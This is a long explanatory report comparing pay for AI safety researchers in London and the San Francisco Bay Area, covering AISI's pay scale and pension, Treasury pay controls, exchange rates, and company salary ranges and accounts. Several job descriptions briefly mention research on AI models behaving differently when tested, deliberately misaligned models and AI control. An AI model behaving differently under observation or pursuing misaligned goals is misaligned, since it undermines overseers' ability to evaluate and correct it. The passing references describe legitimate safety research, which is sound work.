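# Pay and Migration of AI Safety Researchers Between London and the San Francisco Bay Area

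## What is being compared when London and Bay Area pay are set side by side?

AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the work is experimental. A researcher might check whether a language model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested, or deliberately train a small model to misbehave to see whether the usual safeguards catch it. These jobs require the same skills as building commercial AI products, chiefly machine learning and software engineering, so a government or charity hiring a safety researcher often competes with companies that have far more money.

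London and the San Francisco Bay Area (here San Francisco, Berkeley and Silicon Valley, treated as one labour market) are two of the main centres for AI safety research. People who compare pay in the two places often compare different kinds of employer without noticing, and then attribute the whole difference to geography.

### The employers

The main government employer in London is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. AISI traces its launch to the 2023 Bletchley Park summit on its *Careers* page and describes itself there as a research institution inside Britain's science and technology department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce.

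The Bay Area's nonprofits include METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, and FAR.AI, which runs technical safety research. Both are based in Berkeley. AISI names them as possible collaborators in its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* listing for the Model Transparency team, which studies whether tests of AI models can still be trusted. London's nonprofits include the London Initiative for Safe AI, a centre where small safety groups share offices, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which works mostly on policy.

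The companies are Anthropic and OpenAI, headquartered in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind, headquartered in London. All three have staff in both places, and when a company advertises the same job in both, comparing the pay comes close to a controlled comparison. In its London listing for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, Anthropic sought people to work on "AI control" (keeping a system harmless even in hostile or unfamiliar conditions) and "alignment stress-testing" (building deliberately misaligned models to study them). It described San Francisco as the team's hub and expected London recruits to travel there occasionally.

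### What a pay package contains

Base salary is the fixed cash an employee earns each year. An employer may also pay a bonus that depends on results and contribute to a pension. Equity means shares in the employer, or rights to shares, which staff usually earn over several years. Total compensation is the sum of all these, and take-home pay is the cash left after income tax and compulsory social contributions.

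AISI splits its cash pay in a way that can mislead an outsider. According to AISI's *Expression of Interest* listing, in a version from August 2026, the top salary of £145,000 consists of a £74,605 base and a £70,395 technical allowance, the extra that AISI adds to a civil-service salary for specialist skills. The allowance arrives in the monthly pay packet like the rest and, as AISI tells applicants, there are no restrictions on how they spend it. So the figure to put beside a company's base salary is £145,000. Anyone who used £74,605 would roughly halve AISI's pay by mistake. (AISI also uses "take-home salary" for base plus allowance before tax, which is not the usual meaning.)

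The split between base and allowance affects the pension because AISI contributes 28.97% of the base only. At the top of the scale, that is about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if the contribution applied to the full £145,000. In the Model Transparency listing, which closed in June 2026, AISI offered the same £145,000 with a smaller base of £71,525 and a larger allowance, so the pension contribution would have been about £890 a year lower.

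Equity makes the pay differences very large. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay in 2025 averaged $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 people. AISI is part of government and has no shares to offer. Anthropic's San Francisco listing for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* includes equity and benefits in the total package but doesn't state their value.

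Even inside one company, researchers on the same salary can have very different total pay. Suppose two researchers each earn $400,000 and are each granted shares worth $800,000 on joining, which they earn in equal parts over four years. One joins before the company's valuation triples and the other joins after. The early joiner now earns shares worth $600,000 a year, while the late joiner earns $200,000 worth. These figures are invented, but the mechanism is ordinary. While a company is private, shares are also harder to spend than salary, because staff can sell them only when the company or an outside buyer arranges a sale. Anthropic took a step towards changing that on 26 October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to offer shares to the public.

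### The city gap and the employer gap

The city gap is the pay difference between London and the Bay Area for the same job at the same kind of employer. The employer gap is the pay difference between government, nonprofit and company jobs within one city. Three advertised salaries show how much the two gaps can differ. Conversions from here on use £1 = $1.3238, the rate for 12 November 2026 in the Bank of England's *Daily spot exchange rates against Sterling* (2026), unless the text gives another.

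| Job | Advertised yearly salary | Converted |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, London, top of the scale | £145,000 | $192,000 |
| Anthropic, London, alignment research | £260,000–£370,000 | $344,000–$490,000 |
| Anthropic, San Francisco, alignment research | $350,000–$500,000 | £264,000–£378,000 |

The two Anthropic pay ranges date from about the same time. The London range is from June 2026. The San Francisco range was posted by March, and a job-board copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) still listed it on 30 June.

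A researcher who leaves the top of AISI's scale for the bottom of Anthropic's San Francisco range gains about £119,000 in salary. Of that, £115,000 is the employer gap, which the same person could have gained by joining Anthropic's London office. The remaining £4,000 or so is the city gap. Moving to the top of the San Francisco range raises salary by about £233,000, of which £225,000 comes from changing employer. On these salaries, nearly all of the difference is between a government and a company, so a truthful news report that a civil servant left Britain for much higher pay in California could mislead readers into attributing the rise to location.

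This sum leaves out equity, so if Anthropic grants more shares in San Francisco than in London, the gap between the cities is wider than the salaries suggest (the comparison of company pay covers this). It also assumes that a researcher can get the London job. Anthropic warned London applicants that it was giving priority to its San Francisco teams, and that they might not hear back unless they were an unusually strong fit. For some researchers, moving to California may therefore be the practical way to get a company salary, even though that salary is nearly the same in both cities.

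If anything, the table understates the gap between the employers. The £145,000 figure is for AISI's highest level, whereas Anthropic asked for a bachelor's degree or equivalent, significant engineering experience and some experience of empirical AI research, so a like-for-like comparison would often start at a lower AISI level. The pension narrows the gap, but at about £21,600 it offsets only a small part of the £115,000 difference.

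### Why the exchange rate matters

A spot exchange rate is the current price of one currency in another, as the Bank of England explains in *Further details about spot exchange rates data*. The Bank does not treat its published figures as official. The choice of 12 November is arbitrary, but the date needs to be fixed because sterling moved enough during 2026 to change the pay comparison.

At the chosen rate, San Francisco's advertised salaries are about 2% higher than London's. But on 8 May the pound stood at $1.3625 (the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *U.S. Dollars to U.K. Pound Sterling Spot Exchange Rate*, 2026). At that rate the London range is $354,000 to $504,000, slightly more than San Francisco's. By 24 November the pound had fallen to $1.307 (Cooper, 2026, *Pound claws above 19-month low, as dollar pauses after Nvidia-driven rally*), which puts San Francisco about 3% ahead. The two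 cities' salaries are equal at around $1.35, and the pound was close to that on 5 November, when the Bank of England recorded $1.3476.

For this one job, the salary gap between the two cities is too small to distinguish from currency movements. Currency movements don't affect the gap between employers within London, because both salaries are in pounds.

Converting a salary at the market rate also doesn't show how well a researcher would live on it. The usual tool for that is purchasing-power parity, an exchange rate that equalises what money buys in two places. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a month of rent, food and transport costs £3,000 in London and $5,000 in San Francisco. The parity rate for that basket would be $1.67 to the pound, and a London salary of £260,000 would buy what $433,000 buys in San Francisco, well above its market value of $344,000. With different prices,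 the parity value could be below the market value. Published parities usually cover whole countries, but rents in London and San Francisco are far from typical of Britain or the United States, so it is better to work out tax, rent and childcare for each city directly.

The market exchange rate is still the right one for some questions. Someone who plans to send money home, or to save in California and retire in Britain, cares about how many pounds their dollars will buy.

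### What the pay data can and cannot show

Most of the evidence on safety researchers' pay comes from job advertisements, which are public, specific and written by the employer. But an advertised range is only what an employer says it may pay, and the people it hires can cluster anywhere within it. AISI is unusually open about where in the range it expects to hire. In its Model Transparency listing, it gave its whole scale, from £65,000 to £145,000, then told applicants that it expected to hire at level 4 (£85,000 to £95,000), or perhaps level 5 for exceptional candidates. Taking the top of the whole scale as the going rate would overstate level 4 pay by at least £50,000.

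Ranges also change quickly. In January 2026 Anthropic advertised the London alignment job at £250,000 to £270,000. By June the range was £260,000 to £370,000. Anthropic may have raised pay, or it may have widened the range to include more senior people who were already earning that much. The wording also changed from "expected base compensation" to an "annual compensation range", though for research jobs both seem to mean salary without equity.

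Comparing advertisements from different months can easily produce a false pay gap between the cities. In January, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* listing for San Francisco offered $315,000 to $340,000. In March, the top of that range was $500,000. Comparing London's January range with San Francisco's March range would make the top of the San Francisco range look 40% higher. Between listings that ran at the same time, the difference is about 2%.

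The figures employees enter on pay websites are closer to what people actually receive, and they often include equity. But people choose whether to report, and those with a large package or a fresh offer to compare may be more likely to do so. A site that lists safety researchers under "research scientist" mixes them with everyone else who has that title. Because they are a small group, a separate figure for those in London might rest on a handful of entries. Equity figures may not be comparable either, since one person may enter the value of their shares on the day of the grant and another may enter today's value. These sites are useful for checking whether an advertised range is plausible, but they are weak evidence for a difference of a few per cent between two cities.

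Company accounts are harder to dispute, but they give only totals, so outsiders have to calculate averages. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reported that the bill came to about $107,000 per worker per month. The top of the advertised San Francisco range is about $42,000 a month. Unless typical salaries are far above the advertised ones, most of the bill must be something other than salary, probably equity. The average is therefore a useful check on how much the advertisements leave out, but it does not show what a safety researcher earns, because it covers every job and office at the company. An individual's pay can also be far from the average. In the year OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee, its chief executive, Sam Altman, held no equity and, according to Fortune, drew a salary of about $76,000.

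## What do government and nonprofit safety jobs pay in each place?

AISI pays its technical staff on a five-level scale, numbered 3 to 7. It published the whole scale in its listing for a *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, which closed on 6 September 2026. The pension column below is 28.97% of base salary, rounded to the nearest £100.

| Level | Salary | Base | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
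|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,600 |

Everyone at the same level has the same base salary, and only the allowance varies. Levels 6 and 7 also share a base salary, so someone who moves from the top of level 6 to level 7 earns £10,000 more but gets no increase in pension. The civil service probably treats the two levels as one grade, though AISI doesn't say so. Without the allowance, a level 7 researcher would earn slightly less than AISI now pays at the top of level 3.

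People at Level 6 lead teams. In its *Workstream Lead* advert, AISI offered £125,000 to £135,000 for someone to set a team's research direction, hire its members and report to the deputy director of the research unit. One such job, *Workstream Lead, Chem-Bio*, involved co-leading about 20 people. Both adverts include the standard civil-service line that new entrants should expect the minimum of the pay band, so an outsider hired to lead a team would start on £125,000. In its own listings, AISI is more flexible and ties salary to experience and the scope of the role.

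The Chem-Bio advert gives a salary range of £74,605 to £125,000. The lower figure is base salary only, while the upper figure is the minimum for level 6 including the allowance.

### The base rises but the salary doesn't

The top of the scale has stayed at £145,000 since at least April 2025, when the job site Jobijoba carried a copy of an AISI advert. The base at level 7 was then £68,770 and the allowance £76,230. The base rose to £71,525 by June 2026 and £74,605 by September, and each time AISI cut the advertised allowance by the same amount.

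So a base increase of £5,835, or 8.5%, gave new recruits no extra cash, though it raised the pension contribution by about £1,700 a year. The same happened lower down, at level 4. An older advert for a *Research Scientist, AISI* listed a base of £42,495, nearly £5,000 less than in September 2026, but the same salary range of £85,000 to £95,000.

These are offers to new recruits. Existing staff may have kept their full allowance when the base went up, which would have given them a real rise. But inflation has reduced the value of the offer to new level 7 recruits since spring 2025.

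### Does the pension count the allowance?

AISI's adverts are inconsistent about how its pension contribution is calculated. According to its own listings, AISI pays the 28.97% contribution on base salary only. But the *Research Scientist, AISI* advert on the job site Jobs Go Public lists a contribution of £24,624 beside a salary of £85,000, which is 28.97% of the full salary. On the advert's base salary of £42,495, the contribution would be about £12,300.

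The lower figure is almost certainly right, although this doesn't follow from the pension rules alone. The Civil Service Pension Scheme's *Pensionable earnings* says most permanent payments count towards a civil-service pension unless the employer explicitly makes them non-pensionable, so a permanent allowance for specialist skills could have counted. But AISI says it pays the contribution "on the base salary", which suggests that the allowance is explicitly non-pensionable. AISI couldn't make it pensionable on its own, because the Cabinet Office must approve any change to which parts of pay are pensionable.

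The £24,624 looks like a product of the advert template. Whoever fills in the form seems to apply a rate of 28.97% to the lowest advertised salary, whether or not it includes an allowance. Both that advert and the Chem-Bio one, which gives a contribution of £21,613 on a salary of £74,605, use the bottom of the advertised range. An advert for an *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, with a single salary of £44,620, gives £12,926, which is the same rate. The Chem-Bio figure is correct, but because that range happens to start at the base salary, it is weak evidence that only the base counts towards the pension. AISI's explicit statement in its own listings is much stronger evidence.

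Neither figure measures what the pension is worth to a researcher. The Civil Service Pension Scheme's *alpha contributions explained factsheet* states that employer contributions cover the cost of the scheme and don't equal the pension a member has built up. In alpha, the current scheme, each year of work adds 2.32% of that year's pensionable pay to the member's annual pension, according to the BMA's *Civil service pension scheme* guide for doctors.

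At level 7, that comes to about £1,730 a year in retirement for every year worked, before adjustment for inflation. Three years at AISI would earn a pension of about £5,200 a year. If the allowance counted too, the pension would be about £10,100 a year.

At the 2024–25 rates in the BMA's guide, a level 7 researcher would also contribute 7.35% of base salary to the pension, which takes about £5,500 a year out of the £145,000.

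The employer's contribution rate will change from 1 April 2027, according to the UK government's *Civil Service Pension Scheme Great Britain 2024 Actuarial Valuation Results*. The valuation's separate check on the scheme's cost required no action. The £21,600 in the table could therefore rise or fall without changing the pension a researcher earns, which is another reason not to treat it as extra salary.

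### Why the scale stops at £145,000

No published rule sets AISI's maximum at £145,000. Several controls make higher pay harder to offer, but none of them quite explains that number.

The government has a separate pay framework for digital, data and technology (DDaT) staff. AISI places its research jobs outside this framework, on the grounds that they need in-depth expertise in frontier AI safety. The framework therefore doesn't limit these salaries, but AISI is still subject to the Treasury's controls.

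Under HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025), a central government employer needs approval for a new appointment with total pay above £174,000. The chief secretary to the Treasury, a senior minister, makes the decision but has delegated some cases to the civil service's chief operating officer. Allowances count towards the threshold but ordinary pension contributions don't, so a level 7 researcher's pay counts as £145,000. AISI could raise the top of its scale by £29,000, or 20%, without needing this approval.

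The Treasury raised the threshold from £150,000 in July 2025, as Markson (2025) reported in *Treasury hikes threshold for when new salaries require senior minister's approval*. AISI's top salary was already £145,000 by then. The only evidence that AISI may have chosen this figure to avoid the approval process is that it is just under the old threshold, and that motive wouldn't explain why the top salary stayed the same after the threshold rose.

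The annual pay round may be part of the answer. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service pay remit guidance 2026 to 2027* requires departments to get approval from Treasury ministers for pay changes that raise remuneration costs by more than 3.5%. A large increase in AISI's allowances would presumably count towards that threshold, leaving less for the department's other staff. AISI is small compared with a whole department, so the difficulty looks more political than financial.

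The Treasury describes its senior pay controls as scrutiny and not a cap, and parts of government do pay more than AISI's top salary for AI jobs. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office offered up to £163,000 for a director to promote and track the use of AI across departments, as Civil Service World reported in *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026). That is a management job, so it doesn't prove that AISI could pay a researcher as much. It does show that a government salary for AI work can go £18,000 above AISI's scale and still be under the approval threshold. (AISI has since moved into the Cabinet Office itself, as its *AI Security Institute* page on GOV.UK records, after the government abolished the science department in July. Its base salaries could change if it adopts the Cabinet Office's grades.)

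AISI may also pay a few people more than its adverts suggest. It says "most offers" fall between £65,000 and £145,000, so some may be higher. Ministers can approve a higher negotiating range in case an exceptional candidate applies, but the Treasury forbids the employer to advertise that range.

Secondments are another way around the threshold. If a company lends a researcher to the government and keeps paying the salary, the Treasury counts only what the government reimburses. In the Treasury's example, a person on £250,000 can work full time for a public body that repays the company £100,000, without the chief secretary's approval. AISI could use secondments to bring in researchers it could never afford to hire, but only for as long as the company agrees.

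AISI's leaders evidently regard pay as a problem. The Pay and Reward Lead's job includes work on the technical allowance, retention and "non-standard reward approaches", which AISI called top priorities for its director and chief technical officer. Until that work brings results, AISI has to compete partly by offering researchers access to unreleased models from several companies, a direct way to inform government decisions and freedom from product deadlines. Some people will accept a lower salary for these benefits, but estimating how many requires evidence on departures.

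### Faster hiring on the same pay

AISI has received special treatment in how it recruits. Civil-service jobs are normally filled through open competition, which the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI approached it in 2024 because the people AISI wanted to hire were used to starting work about a week after applying.

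The law lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. For AISI, the Commission tried "Class Approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people for particular types of role without open competition if it followed agreed steps, such as technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results, then increased the number of exceptions and extended the method to other organisations.

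None of this changed what AISI could pay. The Commission's account is about speed and scarce skills, and the Treasury's pay controls apply however a candidate is recruited. Those controls also work against fast hiring. The Treasury tells departments to allow at least three weeks for a decision on a salary above the threshold, while some candidates expect the whole hiring process to take one week.

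Faster hiring still helps, because a researcher with a company offer that expires on Friday can't wait for a civil-service competition, even if the salary would have been acceptable. But the Commission describes exceptions to open competition as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period, so people hired this way may not get the permanent job that usually makes up for some of the lower pay in the civil service.

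### The San Francisco office

In 2024 Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced that the institute would open its first overseas office in San Francisco that summer, UKAuthority reported in *AI Safety Institute to set up in San Francisco*. The institute planned to hire a technical team there under a research director. Donelan wanted access to Bay Area talent and to the area's large AI companies. The London headquarters had just over 30 technical staff at the time.

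The institute gave similar reasons in *Announcing our San Francisco office*, and added that it wanted to work closely with its American counterpart. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* also linked the plan to that partnership. None of the three accounts mentions pay. With an office in San Francisco, recruits would not have had to move to London, but AISI would still have competed for them with companies that could offer shares.

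AISI's recruitment showed no sign of the office by autumn 2026. In October, all eight posts on its job board were in London. In November, its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, listed a London office and similar government offices in six other British cities, but none abroad. AISI may have opened the office and later closed it, or may never have run it on the scale Donelan described. Either way, a Bay Area researcher who wanted to work for AISI in late 2026 would have had to move to Britain.

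### The Alan Turing Institute

AISI seems to pay less than companies do but more than other public-interest research employers in London. In October and November 2026, The Alan Turing Institute, a charity that serves as Britain's national institute for AI and data science, advertised £46,415 to £52,494 for a research associate and £57,000 to £59,000 for a senior research associate. Both ranges are below the minimum for AISI's level 3. The Turing offered £96,000 to £115,000 for its Partner Scientist and Distinguished Scientist posts, so its highest advertised scientist salary would reach only the top of AISI's level 5.

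AISI offers team leads about £50,000 more than The Alan Turing Institute does. In June 2026 the Turing offered £70,179 to £85,000 for a security team lead on a two-year contract, compared with £125,000 to £135,000 for an AISI workstream lead. The jobs may differ in scope, and much of the Turing's work isn't AI safety, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain all of it. Both jobs are in London, yet the gap is more than ten times the roughly £4,000 difference between the bottom of Anthropic's salary ranges in London and San Francisco.

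Nearly all of AISI's pay advantage over the Turing comes from the technical allowance. On base salary alone, AISI's level 3 would pay about £6,600 less than the Turing's lowest research associate salary, and its level 7 would pay £21,400 less than the lowest Distinguished Scientist salary.

The Alan Turing Institute seems to give annual pay rises. In June it advertised a security researcher job at £45,505 to £51,465. In November, both ends of its research associate range were exactly 2% higher, which suggests a general pay award on the same grade. AISI's advertised salaries didn't change over the same months.

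### CAISI and the nonprofits

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a poor guide to Bay Area pay. Its staff are federal employees, so their salaries depend on US government pay rules rather than on what San Francisco companies offer. Like AISI, CAISI has no shares to give its staff. Comparing the two would mostly show how British and American civil service pay differ. Most AISI researchers who moved to the Bay Area would also leave government for a company or nonprofit, so the change of employer would affect their pay as well as the change of location.

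These government salaries leave open how nonprofit pay differs between London and the Bay Area. Nonprofits such as METR and FAR.AI in Berkeley, or the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, don't have to follow civil-service pay rules. A fair comparison would match jobs as well as cities, because comparing METR's engineers with the Centre for the Governance of AI's policy researchers would mix up the effects of location and occupation.

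The official records are hard to compare too. American charities file a yearly tax return, Form 990, that names their leaders and best-paid staff and gives each person's pay. British charity accounts usually give only the number of employees in each £10,000 band above £60,000. An American nonprofit can therefore look generous simply because its filing shows what the people at the top earn. A research organisation set up as an ordinary company doesn't have to publish either kind of record.

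Nonprofit pay in the two cities will tend to converge if a funder applies one salary norm to every group it supports. If the funder instead lets each group match local company offers, nonprofit pay will reflect any gap in company pay between the cities.

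## Do AI companies pay safety researchers less in London than in San Francisco?

Anthropic doesn't pay safety researchers lower salaries in London than in San Francisco. It has advertised the same alignment job in both cities since early 2025, and the London salary range has usually been close to the San Francisco range converted into pounds. OpenAI's highest advertised salaries match between the two cities but its lowest don't, and Google DeepMind doesn't publish its London pay. Shares can be worth more than salary and are harder to compare, though OpenAI's British accounts show no sign that its London staff receive fewer.

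### Anthropic's alignment job

Dividing the San Francisco salary in dollars by the London salary in pounds gives an implied exchange rate, at which both jobs would pay the same. If it is close to the market rate, the company pays about the same in both cities. For example, if Anthropic paid 20% less in London when the pound was worth $1.33, the implied rate would be about $1.66.

| When advertised | London | San Francisco | Implied rate (bottom, top) | Market rate |
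|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to early March 2025 | £230,000–£515,000 | $280,000–$625,000 | $1.22, $1.21 | about $1.23 in January |
| Around 1 April 2025 | £225,000–£500,000 | $280,000–$690,000 | $1.24, $1.38 | about $1.29 |
| January 2026 | £250,000–£270,000 | $315,000–$340,000 | $1.26, $1.26 | about $1.35 |
| March to June 2026 | £260,000–£370,000 | $350,000–$500,000 | $1.35, $1.35 | $1.36 in early May |

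The earliest London range comes from a copy of the advert on the careers site Taro, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*. In that period, and in both periods of 2026, the implied exchange rate was almost the same at the bottom and top of the range. Anthropic therefore probably sets a range in dollars, converts both ends at one rate and rounds the result. The rates would be unlikely to match so closely if it based London pay on what other London employers offer. At $1.35 to the pound, for example, $350,000 and $500,000 come to about £259,000 and £370,000, and the London range was £260,000 to £370,000.

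The exception is spring 2025, when Anthropic's maximum salary in London was about 6% lower than in San Francisco at the market exchange rate. On 3 April the top salary in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* was £500,000, but by 30 March the company had raised the San Francisco maximum to $690,000. Anthropic had probably converted the London range from an older San Francisco range and not yet updated it. A copy of its San Francisco advert from early March lists a maximum of $625,000, which is exactly £500,000 at $1.25 to the pound, and the bottom of the range fits the same rate.

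In January 2026, by contrast, London salaries were worth about 7% more than San Francisco ones, because the pound had risen to about $1.35 while the salaries still implied a rate of $1.26. Anthropic then raised the bottom of the range by 11% in San Francisco but only 4% in London. The larger rise made the two ranges about equal again rather than favouring San Francisco.

This change probably happened around the start of March. Anthropic was still advertising the old London range on 23 February, and its San Francisco advert with the new range is dated 6 March.

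Anthropic seems to set equivalent base pay ranges for London and San Francisco, but changes in the pound's exchange rate then open a gap between them until the next update. The gap has been as large as 7%, and has favoured each city at different times. None of these ranges suggests that base pay is consistently lower in London.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The closest match between OpenAI's London and San Francisco listings is *Researcher, Training*, a job designing the company's main models, not a safety job. In June 2026 the London salary was £170,000 to £445,000 plus equity. In November the San Francisco version was listed at $300,000 to $600,000 plus equity. The top salaries imply a rate of $1.35 to the pound, the same as Anthropic's. The bottom salaries imply $1.76, so at the market rate the lowest London salary is about 25% below the lowest San Francisco one.

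OpenAI may pay its less experienced researchers less in London, or it may be willing to hire more junior people there. The two adverts ask for nearly the same skills, so they don't show which is true. The comparison also depends on the adverts' dates. In May, a job-board copy of OpenAI's *Researcher* advert listed a San Francisco range of $360,000 to $440,000. Compared with that range, London pay would be more than a third lower at the bottom and about a third higher at the top. Differences that large in opposite directions are better evidence of how widely OpenAI draws its ranges than of a pay gap between the cities.

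Most of the pay OpenAI publishes for safety work is for jobs in California. In June 2026, it offered alignment researchers in San Francisco $295,000 to $500,000 plus equity. Its London listing for *Data Scientist, Safety*, which covers work such as measuring harmful behaviour and testing safety classifiers, gives no salary. OpenAI did publish pay for a London engineer on its integrity team, but in dollars, at $221,000 to $370,000 (about £167,000 to £280,000) plus equity. At $1.30 to the pound, $221,000 equals £170,000, so OpenAI may use £170,000 as the minimum for several technical jobs in London.

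Google DeepMind advertised the same safety job in London and California within a month of each other. The engineers would study how AI systems come to pursue the wrong goals, and build controls for systems that act on their own. The London advert, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), listed no salary. The California advert listed a salary of $174,000 to $253,000, a target bonus of 15% and equity. California requires most employers to state a pay range in job adverts and Britain doesn't, which probably explains why only the California advert included one.

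Adverts for senior posts can also omit London pay. In June 2026, Google DeepMind let applicants for a senior post choose between London and Mountain View in Silicon Valley. *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) gave pay only for the United States, at $262,000 to $365,000 plus a target bonus of 25% and equity, so London applicants could not tell from the advert whether they would earn the same salary for the same job.

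Pay varies widely between AI companies in the Bay Area. Anthropic's San Francisco salary range starts at twice the minimum of DeepMind's Californian range for safety engineers, and the top of DeepMind's senior range is only $15,000 above Anthropic's minimum. The jobs aren't at identical grades, and DeepMind's bonus narrows the difference, but a Bay Area researcher could gain far more salary by changing companies than an Anthropic researcher could by changing cities.

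DeepMind's minimum salary in California converts to about £131,000, roughly what AISI pays a team lead. If DeepMind pays similar salaries in London, a senior AISI researcher who joined it might gain little in salary, and most of the financial benefit would come from the bonus and shares. The £115,000 difference between the top of AISI's pay scale and Anthropic's London minimum shouldn't be generalised to other companies.

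### What company accounts add

British subsidiaries of American companies file their own accounts, which can be used to calculate a rough average for pay, including shares, for British staff alone.

Ingham (2026) reported in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* that OpenAI's British company had an average of 110 staff in 2025. It spent £87.3 million on wages and salaries (about £794,000 per person) and £168 million on share-based pay (about £1.5 million per person).

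The British average for shares is worth about $2 million, compared with about $1.5 million per employee across OpenAI in the same year. If OpenAI gave London staff much smaller share grants for the same work, the British average should be lower than the company average, unless the London office had unusually senior staff, which it may well have had. The average salary of £794,000 is far above the £445,000 maximum for the London training job, so a few very large packages or one-off bonuses probably raised the figures. The comparison is evidence against a large London discount at OpenAI, but it can't show that two people in the same job receive the same grant.

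The accounts also cover many people who aren't researchers. OpenAI attributed £117.8 million of its British costs to research and development and £264.1 million to administration, and the office also sells products. Companies calculate the cost of staff shares under accounting rules, so the recorded cost may differ from what staff could sell the shares for.

Anthropic's British costs were lower, though the latest detailed figures are older. According to City AM's *Anthropic*, an article on the company's accounts for 2024, it had 43 staff in Britain and spent £12.3 million on wages and £9.6 million on share-based pay. That is about £286,000 in wages and £223,000 in shares per person. The average wage fits the London salary ranges of early 2025, which makes the adverts more believable as a guide to real pay. (If 43 was the number of staff at the end of the year, the true averages were higher,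 because Anthropic had started the year with six.)

Anthropic's British staff cost almost £560,000 each in 2024, including pensions and social contributions. OpenAI's cost about twice as much that year, at about £1.1 million each, if its reported headcount of 55 is an average. Both companies are in London and compete for many of the same people.

Comparing Anthropic's British average for 2024 with its worldwide average for 2026 reveals almost nothing about how location affects pay, because the company's shares rose in value so fast. *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026 and had about 5,300 employees by the end of September. Even divided by that later, larger headcount, the spending comes to about $595,000 per person for six months. The British average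 is equivalent to about $740,000 for a full year, a much lower rate. But Anthropic's valuation was about $183 billion in September 2025, and after its October 2026 filing it could have been worth up to $2 trillion.

DeepMind's accounts don't allow the same calculation. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, other Alphabet companies employ DeepMind's staff and charge DeepMind for them. Those charges came to £1.01 billion in 2024, but the accounts don't give the number of staff they covered.

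### What equal salaries can hide

A company can use the same salary range in both cities and still pay Londoners less by hiring them at a lower level. Anthropic's London range is £110,000 wide, while the difference between the tops of the London and San Francisco ranges is about £8,000. Placing one recruit near the bottom of the range and a similar recruit near the middle would affect their pay far more than location would. In its June 2026 London advert, Anthropic said the experience required would depend on the job's internal level, but it didn't say which levels the salary range covered.

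Share grants raise the same problem, because Anthropic offers equity in both London and San Francisco without stating an amount. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s Irish staff poised to benefit from IPO following €8.4m share awards* (2026), employees in Dublin received share options and restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that staff receive if they stay long enough. The largest unknown in the comparison is still whether a researcher in London gets as many shares as one at the same level in San Francisco.

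London staff can keep less of a stock grant than San Francisco staff who receive the same one, even before any difference in income tax. Staff in both countries generally owe income tax on restricted stock units when they receive the shares. But in Britain, an employer and employee can also agree that the employee will pay the employer's 15% social contribution on the shares. An American employer can't pass on its payroll tax in this way.

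The chances of promotion probably differ too, and Anthropic's job adverts offer some evidence of this. In London, it was recruiting in two areas, AI control and alignment stress-testing. Its San Francisco advert listed those two and five others, including supervising models more capable than people and assessing new models before release. A London researcher who wanted to work in one of the other areas might have to move to another city.

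Anthropic has also become less keen to expand the team outside its San Francisco hub. Its London advert didn't include the warning that San Francisco had priority in April 2025, but Anthropic had added it by January 2026 and kept it in June. In its San Francisco advert in March 2025, Anthropic preferred people in the Bay Area but was open to anyone who could spend a quarter of their time there. It had removed that option by January 2026.

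A small team far from the main office has fewer lead positions, and its members have fewer chance conversations with the people who allocate projects. If that delays a promotion by a few years, the lost pay could easily exceed any difference in starting salary. But this is a plausible guess about careers in branch offices, and job adverts don't include data on how quickly Anthropic promotes people in either place.

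For DeepMind the disadvantage may be reversed, because its headquarters are in London. Its London and California adverts for safety engineers are nearly identical, but DeepMind says only in the London one that the team advises executive leadership on safety. Someone who wants to influence the company's decisions might do better in London, even if California pays more.

### Safety research and other research

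The most widely reported London salary is much higher than anything Anthropic has recently offered for alignment work. In May 2026, City AM's *London AI jobs boom as Anthropic salaries hit £630k* described six research engineering jobs with salaries of up to £630,000 before share options. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling* (2026) had that maximum and involved developing the company's next generation of language models.

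The minimum salary was £260,000 for both the scaling job and alignment research, but the maximums differed by £260,000. OpenAI's adverts in San Francisco have a similar pattern. Alignment researchers start at $295,000 and training researchers at $300,000, but the maximum is $500,000 for alignment and $600,000 for training.

One explanation is that companies pay more for experienced people who can improve their products directly. City AM pointed to the small number of engineers who have trained models on a very large scale. Another explanation is that the adverts for model-building jobs cover more grades. Anthropic's adverts give this second explanation some support. Its maximum advertised pay for alignment work in London went from £500,000 in April 2025 to £270,000 in January 2026 and then to £370,000. Anthropic probably changed which levels the advert covered, since it is unlikely to have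 cut senior researchers' pay nearly in half and then partly restored it.

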